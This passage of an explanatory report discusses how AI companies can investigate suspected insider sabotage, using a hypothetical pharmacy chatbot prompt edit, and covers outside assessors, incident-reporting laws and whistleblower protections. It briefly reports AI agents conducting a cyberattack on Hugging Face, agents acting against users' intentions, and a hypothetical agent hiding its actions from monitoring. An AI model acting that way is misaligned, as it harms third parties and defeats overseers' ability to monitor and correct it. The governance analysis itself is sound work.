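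Meanwhile, a public inquiry under Lady Justice Thirlwall accepted that Letby was guilty and examined how the hospital had responded. It concluded that earlier safeguarding action could have saved some babies (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026, *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*). Doctors had repeatedly raised concerns. The hospital moved Letby to office work in July 2016 and commissioned an outside review of the unit, but did not bring in the police until May 2017.

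If the convictions are right, managers treated a suspected crime as a question about staffing and working relationships, and a review of the unit's services was unlikely to identify a murderer. If the defence is right, investigators read failures of care as the acts of one person once they had a suspect, and the hospital and the courts may have missed problems that could harm other babies. Both possibilities support written criteria for transferring a case and a safety inquiry that continues after the transfer, but neither shows how low the threshold for transfer should be.

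The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations* would set a very low threshold for acting on a suspicion of deliberate harm. NHS England would have to issue a one-page Suspicion of Deliberate Harm Protocol by 31 March 2027. Under the protocol, when somebody raises a suspicion in good faith, managers must act on it immediately, even if they don't believe it or the person raising it is unsure. They can take no further action only if the concern is obviously irrational or malicious, and they must record that assessment. The first step would probably be to move the suspected person away from patients. Employment contracts would oblige hospital staff to follow the protocol.

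Lowden's *Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) reports that the inquiry also criticised a "no blame" culture. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Has the NHS “Just Culture” Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), interprets this as a concern that the health service has sometimes looked so hard for system failures that it became reluctant to hold individuals accountable, not as a call to return to punishment. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, drew attention to a different finding in a statement, saying that staff at the hospital had feared disciplinary action for raising safety concerns (Taylor, 2026, *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report*).

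These two findings are compatible, because a hospital can be slow to suspect a nurse and still frighten the doctors who voice a suspicion. Just culture usually focuses on people who report their own mistakes, but an AI company also needs to protect an engineer who reports a colleague in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

However, the company shouldn't use Thirlwall's low threshold for every decision. The threshold suits protective steps such as moving a neonatal nurse to other duties. That move is painful but reversible, and a baby might die if the hospital waits a week. The same threshold would be far too low for searching an engineer's private messages, especially as public suspicion can last for years after the company clears someone.

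### A procedure for the pharmacy company

The procedure below combines these precedents with the security practices described earlier. It is not an industry standard, and no company is known to have tested it in this form.

Before anything goes wrong, the company appoints a safety lead, a security lead and a gatekeeper who reports to neither. The gatekeeper decides what passes between the two teams and writes down the reasons. The gatekeeper could be a senior person from another product or someone outside the company.

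At 9:20, once the old prompt is back, the security team copies the logs, the prompt's history, the device and network records and the transcript of any AI agent involved. It also suspends the engineer's access for a day, which needs much less justification than an accusation. An example from Ezell and colleagues gives a reason to save the state of the bot's tools as well. They describe a support agent that gives generic advice when a usage limit stops it from looking up a customer's orders. An investigator who saved only the pharmacy prompt could miss a similar fault in the drug database.

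The safety interviews begin that afternoon. They take place one at a time because nobody has ruled out sabotage. Before the first question, the interviewer hands over a page of terms:

- The purpose is to learn how the edit reached customers. The engineer may refuse to answer and may bring an adviser.
- The company will not use the engineer's answers to discipline them, or as leads to other evidence against them.
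- The safety team will pass on an answer, with the engineer's name, if the engineer admits intending harm or if somebody is still in danger.
- A court or a government agency may be able to obtain the interview notes. The company will warn the engineer first if the law allows it.
- Logs and other existing records have no protection, and the security team already has them.

As in the experiment with police trainees, the interviewer asks the engineer for the whole story before showing them any of the log. If the case later goes to security, a dishonest engineer will have learned little about the evidence.

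The gatekeeper applies written criteria for moving the case. For prompt edits they might look like this:

| Enough to move the case to security | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|
| Device or network records suggest that an outsider used the account | The edit was unreviewed, like most of the team's |
| Somebody disguised the edit or altered records before any harm occurred | The engineer was slow to come forward |
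| The damage returned by a new route after the company had blocked the old one | The same fault came back in the same way |
| Existing messages contain a threat to do damage or an offer of money for it | The engineer had quarrelled with a manager |

One item from the left-hand column is enough to open a security inquiry, but not to accuse anyone. A colleague who has only a bad feeling about the edit can tell the gatekeeper. As in Thirlwall's protocol, the gatekeeper considers protective steps the same day and records the reason if there are none to take.

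When the case moves to the security team, the gatekeeper hands over facts that exist independently of the interviews, such as log entries, and withholds what people said. This is hardest when an interview contradicts the records. Suppose the engineer tells the safety team that they were asleep at 2:10, but a door badge record puts them in the office at 2:05. The safety team doesn't report the contradiction. The security team already has the badge record and can ask the engineer about it in its own interview, after giving its own warning. The security team will sometimes work more slowly because it can't see what the engineer told the safety team. But if the safety team reported contradictions, any engineer with a poor memory would have good reason to refuse the safety interview.

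An engineer who admits wanting to hurt customers gets no protection, just as NASA forwards confessions to crimes. A saboteur who reads the terms won't confess to the safety inquiry, but would be unlikely to confess to the security team either.

The safety inquiry continues after a transfer, as the Board's does. Its investigators can still test whether the added sentence caused the bad answers and count how many other people skipped review. They leave interviews with the suspect and any likely witnesses to the security team unless both leads agree on a time and a list of topics.

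Within, say, two weeks, the company gives staff an account of how the edit went live, without names. The security team may withhold details, but it has to give the gatekeeper a reason and a date for reviewing the decision, because temporary secrecy easily becomes permanent without one. When the case closes, the company tells staff whether it found that anyone intended harm. xAI did not say this publicly after the Grok edit of May 2025. If the company has cleared the engineer, it tells the engineer in writing.

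The procedure works best when the cause is a hasty engineer or a stolen account. A hasty engineer can explain the demonstration and the complaints that afternoon. If the account was stolen, the company can use the device records to refer the case to security before anyone has questioned the engineer's character. A careful saboteur who copied the team's habits and told a plausible story would probably get their access back. A security inquiry alone might do no better with the same logs, but it would have kept the person under suspicion for longer. The second approval that the company now requires for every prompt edit gives it some protection.

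### Courts, lawyers and distrust

The company controls its own discipline, so it can keep a promise not to punish an engineer for what they say in an interview. It has much less control over the courts. If a customer sues after combining two medicines, the customer's lawyers will ask for the interview notes, and no US federal law protects such notes at an AI company the way English law protects those of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). A prosecutor might ask for them too.

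The company can promise less, as the terms above do, and write down less. NASA doesn't keep reporters' names, so it can't hand them over. But a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the relevant documents it already has, so it must decide before a frank interview what to write down, rather than destroy the notes afterward. Interviewers could, for instance, record causes in general terms and leave out who described them. This works badly in a team of twelve, where everyone knows whose account made the edit. The record may also lack details that a later investigator needs.

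Another answer is to put lawyers in charge of the inquiry. American law can protect communications made to get legal advice, and documents prepared because of an expected lawsuit, from disclosure to an opponent. Companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the technical experts after a data breach. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people involved in breach response. They found that lawyers often told the experts not to recommend security improvements, limited their direct contact with the client, and restricted who at the client could see the findings. Sometimes the lawyers asked the experts not to write a report at all. As a result, the engineers who could fix the weakness might never learn exactly what it was.

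The interviews can't show how often this leads to a second breach. But if the pharmacy company's lawyers ran its safety inquiry this way, the company would lose most of its reason for holding one.

Courts have sometimes accepted a division between an ordinary investigation and one directed by lawyers. After the retailer Target lost customers' card data in 2013, it ran both, using the lawyers' investigation to prepare for litigation. In 2015 a federal court let Target keep most of the lawyers' material confidential, partly because the ordinary investigation was genuine. The law firm Clark Hill made a similar argument after a hack and lost in 2021, because the court saw little sign that its supposed ordinary investigation had produced any findings. Capital One lost in 2020 because its consultants would have written much the same report without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with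 about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

Under these rulings, a company benefits from keeping the inquiries separate in practice but is penalised for circulating a report that its lawyers want to protect. It makes sense for a company to put its lawyers in charge of the security inquiry only, and to write the safety report assuming that an opponent may read it in court.

A lawyer can reasonably object that this report may cost the company millions. American evidence rules prevent a customer from using the later repair to prove negligence, but many courts have admitted the analysis that led to it. The company can ask its lawyers to check the report for careless wording and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. If the lawyers want to remove the cause of the failure from the report, someone senior has to weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the harm of another 2:10 edit.

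Staff may also doubt that the two teams are separate, because they see the safety lead and the security lead having lunch together and know that the same chief executive can overrule both. After the dismissals at OpenAI, researchers at other companies have reason to be sceptical of assurances they can't check, so calling the gatekeeper independent won't persuade them.

Publishing figures might help persuade staff that the company keeps its promises. Each year it could tell them how many safety interviews it held, how many cases moved to security, and whether it ever broke the terms. Staff representatives could inspect the gatekeeper's decisions with names removed. NASA's record is persuasive partly because it covers decades, while a new programme has to start with a few cases in which people take the risk and come to no harm. One broken promise could undo the trust built by those cases, so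 a manager who wants to break the terms of an interview "just this once" should consider what the company would lose over the next ten incidents.

In a small company, one person may run security, review the prompts and manage the engineer. That person can't forget a confession when deciding whether to dismiss the engineer. The simplest fix is for someone from finance, or a hired investigator, to conduct the interviews and return only a list of causes. If even that is too expensive, the company shouldn't promise protection it can't provide. It can tell engineers that the same manager will hear their account and decide what happens, and still commit to treating people who own up early leniently. Engineers will be less open with the company, but it won't have misled them.

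### What outside assessors can add

Small companies could share an outside body that receives reports, as NASA does. Larger ones have begun admitting outside assessors, though mainly to study their models. One argument for admitting them comes from *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, which points out that just after an incident the company will have the fastest access to the evidence but also strong commercial and political reasons to settle on a story too soon.

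On 28 July 2026, METR proposed a way to organise such investigations, having already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent seriously violates people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would establish which models took part and under what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and ask whether the company's planned fix would address it.

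The researchers would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish basic facts. METR's six days at OpenAI that summer were much closer to the narrower kind.

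Access became more regular that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners stationed inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

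The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't turn them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Still, the access has produced criticism. In a November review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its own assessment of that speed-up, published the same day, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is a fair security reason, but readers have to trust METR's description of evidence they can't see.

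Assessors can also find process gaps before an incident, when nobody has to explain a mistake or defend their character. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise, published in October 2026, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents and found a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring also found several.

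Their value in an insider case depends on who did the damage. If an AI agent made the 2:10 edit, METR's methods suit the problem well, because the assessors could give the same agent the same task many times and count how often it rewrites the prompt. If a person made the edit, expertise in models won't reveal whether that person wanted customers to come to harm. METR can't compel testimony, and its staff are no better placed to recognise a lie than a good personnel investigator.

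Assessors also add to insider risk, because anyone with authorised access is an insider. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company can reduce this risk by having assessors work on its own premises and machines, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI.

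An assessor could still fill NASA's role in the two-inquiry arrangement by interviewing staff, withholding their names and giving the company only the causes. This would need separate terms from an agreement to study models. The assessor would have to say what it would do with a confession, and the company would have to give up any right to see the notes. Employees would need written permission that named the assessor and the channel to use. The permission would also have to cover subjects that came up unexpectedly, as training did during METR's inquiry at OpenAI.

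## What the law requires staff and companies to disclose, and whom it protects

A company can promise not to use an engineer's safety interview to punish them, but it must still report the incident to the government if the law requires it. The law also prohibits employers from punishing some people for what they disclose. In the United States, most AI-specific rules come from individual states.

### What companies have to report

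California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have started to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
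- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight.
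- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the statute, the developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, though a California Assembly committee summary gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, but state officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

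The 2:10 edit would not have to be reported even if the pharmacy company were a frontier developer and a customer had died. The edit changed a prompt, not the model's weights, and the bot gave bad advice without escaping anyone's control. A spy who copied a model's weights would not trigger the reporting duty either, unless someone was later hurt. Most of the failures that put a company's own staff under suspicion therefore fall outside that duty.

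California considered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face below the reporting threshold of its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's agents had carried out the cyberattack, but nobody was known to have died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

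The governor signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies this deadline as a clear departure from California's law, which allows 15 days. The contents of a report are nearly the same in both states, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

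The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One customer hospitalized after taking the wrong combination of medicines could be enough. The duties depend on what each company supplied. A provider of a "high-risk" AI system reports to a national authority, but the EU has moved to postpone most of the rules for such systems until December 2027 or, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. A provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, has had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025. The AI Office gained the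 power to enforce that duty a year later.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents, where the law says only "without undue delay". The deadlines apply to companies that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

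| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
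| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

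The code therefore covers the theft of weights even before anyone is hurt, and its wording also appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. European officials must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information in the reports, though they may share information with other authorities that need it for their work.

The federal government has added no comparable duty. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord promising independent auditors and stronger internal controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called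 the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. None of the four commitments Duball summarises would require companies to report incidents or protect employees who report them.

### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or using a contract or policy to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities, but it may leave out an engineer who maintains the deployment tool and notices that anyone can bypass its checks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports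 criticism that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53's own rules, for example by ignoring the safety framework it published. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong. The law protects the disclosure only if it goes to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

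Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on what the company has done in response. If a dismissed employee shows that the report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects people in any job who report suspected violations of the law to the government or to someone at work with authority to deal with them. Section 1102.5 doesn't protect someone who reports a danger without suspecting a violation, so SB 53's extra protection matters most to a safety researcher who sees a catastrophic danger that legislators have not yet prohibited.

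The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. New York's general labour law already fills part of this gap by protecting employees and many contractors who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report dangers from AI, violations of federal law, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology. The bill went to committee and had not become law by September 2026, when Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI.

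The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already makes people throughout the United States immune from trade-secret liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. An employee can therefore show incident logs to their own lawyer to ask whether the company broke the law, without being liable for trade-secret theft. But the immunity doesn't cover other crimes committed to get the logs, and it doesn't stop the company from dismissing the employee.

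The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects far more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They may report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority, and the AI Office has run a confidential channel since November 2025. They may go public only as a last resort, for instance when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then penalises the person who reported, it must prove it had other, legitimate grounds.

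### An engineer who admits skipping a review

All these laws are written for people who know about a danger or a wrong and want to report it, but the engineer most useful to a safety investigation may know only about their own mistake.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that a second person will review any change that gives an AI agent more access to the company's systems. An engineer in a hurry skips the review. The agent damages some files, nobody is hurt, and the engineer admits skipping the review to an internal inquiry.

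SB 53 may protect the engineer's admission of the shortcut, but not the mistake itself. A large developer must follow its own framework, so the admission discloses a possible violation. To be protected, the engineer would have to be a covered employee and tell someone on the statute's list. A manager qualifies, but an outside investigator hired to conduct the interviews, as the previous section suggested for small companies, does not. An engineer who is not a covered employee would have to rely on section 1102.5.

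Even then, the company may punish the engineer for skipping the review, though not for reporting it. A lawyer for the engineer could argue that punishing the shortcut amounts to punishing the report if the company would never have learned of the shortcut otherwise, so the company could not show that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2016 in *Koziara v. BNSF Railway*. A railway worker had reported an injury, and the resulting investigation turned up an allegation that he had taken railway ties home without permission. The railway dismissed him for theft. A jury found for the worker, but the appeals court ruled that the injury report was not a legal cause of the dismissal merely because it had prompted the investigation. The case concerned a different statute, so a California court could rule differently, but an engineer would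 be unwise to count on it.

The pharmacy engineer has less protection. Their employer is not a frontier developer, no rule required a second approval, and admitting that they edited the prompt in a hurry would not necessarily reveal a breach of any law. Neither SB 53 nor the trade-secret immunity would prevent the company from dismissing them. In general, these laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing but not people who admit a mistake. The exception is an admission that also reveals a violation, though the law may then protect the engineer only from punishment for speaking, not for the mistake itself.

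European aviation law stops an airline from using an employee's own report against them, and the same rule protects colleagues mentioned in the report. Outside the two exceptions described earlier, this protection applies even if the mistake broke a law or endangered many people. Except under criminal law, governments also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they learn about only through such a report. NASA's programme offers similar but narrower protection from the regulator.

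*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the reporter's anonymity and what happens after the report as separate design choices. California has made the reports companies file confidential, but it has not decided what should happen to an engineer whose mistake a report describes. Legislators could copy the aviation rule, but security teams would reasonably want to know whether a saboteur could exploit it by quickly filing a contrite report.

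### A researcher who gives incident data to an outside assessor

Suppose a safety researcher at the same developer has transcripts in which an agent hides its actions from the monitoring system. The researcher thinks the company is playing down this behavior and gives the transcripts to an outside assessor.

A researcher who shares approved material with an approved recipient has little need of a whistleblower law, because the company's approval should defeat a claim that they stole a secret. The approval won't necessarily protect their job, since most American employees work "at will", meaning that the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. It would be better if the approval also said in writing that the company will not discipline anyone for disclosures within its terms, and the researcher should keep a copy.

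A researcher who shares information with an outside assessor without approval has little legal protection in California. The assessor is not the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague, so SB 53 doesn't protect the disclosure, even if the researcher is a covered employee and is right about the danger. This could matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where Korbak says the company objected to conversations with METR. The trade-secret immunity probably doesn't apply either. The disclosure must be made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and an assessor who wants to learn why an agent misbehaves has a different purpose. The immunity covers disclosures made "directly or indirectly" to officials, so the researcher might argue that the assessor was a way of reaching the government, but the disclosure would still have to meet the purpose requirement.

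The same researcher could take the transcripts in confidence to their own lawyer and decide with the lawyer whether to report to the Attorney General. The trade-secret immunity would cover both disclosures if their purpose was to report a suspected violation, and SB 53 would forbid retaliation for the report to the Attorney General if the law's other conditions were met. This route is slower, and the Attorney General's office may have nobody who can interpret the transcripts as well as the assessor could. The assessor could report a critical safety incident itself, because California accepts reports from the public, but that would not protect the researcher who supplied the evidence.

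In Europe an assessor is not normally a recognised recipient either, but a company could make it one by appointing it to run the company's internal reporting channel, which the whistleblower directive allows. A researcher who used that channel to report a suspected breach of the AI Act would then have legal protection. Reports about a danger that broke no law might still be unprotected, so the company would need to cover those by contract.

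The company has a reasonable interest in keeping these lists short. An official who receives a secret is legally bound to confidentiality, while an assessor's duties come mainly from its contract, which may not cover a disclosure the company didn't approve. If any organisation could qualify by calling itself an assessor, a spy could set one up. Legislators could prevent this by adding only assessors that a public body has accredited and bound to secrecy.

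### What a company can know in 72 hours

An incident report can also harm an employee who never spoke to anyone, because by the reporting deadline the company may know whose account made a change but not who was using it or why.

The American forms require little information. A report in California contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It needn't state anybody's intent or a root cause. But the company may have to judge someone's conduct to decide whether an event meets the law's definitions. To decide whether an AI agent's cyberattack falls within SB 53, for instance, the company must judge whether the agent acted without meaningful human oversight. If an engineer secretly directed the attack, it is a crime by an insider and may not be reportable, but otherwise it may be the kind of event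 the law was written for. Identifying "unauthorized access" likewise requires deciding what a person was entitled to do. A company can therefore have to take a position on the central question of the security inquiry to complete a safety report.

Under New York's act as first signed, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. This gives companies time to assess what happened, but it also gives those nervous about reporting a reason to delay the determination.

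A company will find it awkward to withdraw a cause it has already stated. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption from records requests doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its copy, and Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face. A company that wrote "employee error" in the first week and found sabotage in the fifth would have to explain the change to a regulator and perhaps to a jury. Companies also state causes early when no legal deadline applies. In May 2025, xAI took about two days to announce an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt.

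Speed matters because if an agent has broken into one company, others need to check their own systems, and two weeks is a long wait. Koch and two co-authors point to further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including one, affecting a German-language wiki, that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

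Reporting quickly does less damage if the first report contains only what the company has established. If the pharmacy company had to report within 72 hours, it could write: "A change made from an employee's account at 2:10 led the bot to give dangerous answers. We reproduced the fault by adding and removing the sentence. We do not yet know who made the change or why." That gives a regulator enough to issue an urgent warning. Blaming "human error" or "a rogue employee" would be a guess. Before the company sends the report, the gatekeeper could check it for such guesses and for anything that came from a protected statement. The company should also warn interviewees, in the terms it gives them, that it may have to report facts about the incident but will leave out their names where the law permits.

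Companies must report much more under the European code than on the American forms, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which could make the problem worse. But a company can record that it does not yet have some of the information. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. European aviation has a similar sequence, with 72 hours to notify the authority, 30 days for preliminary results of the analysis and, in principle, three months for final ones. In California a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, so its first guess about an employee can stay in the state's files permanently.
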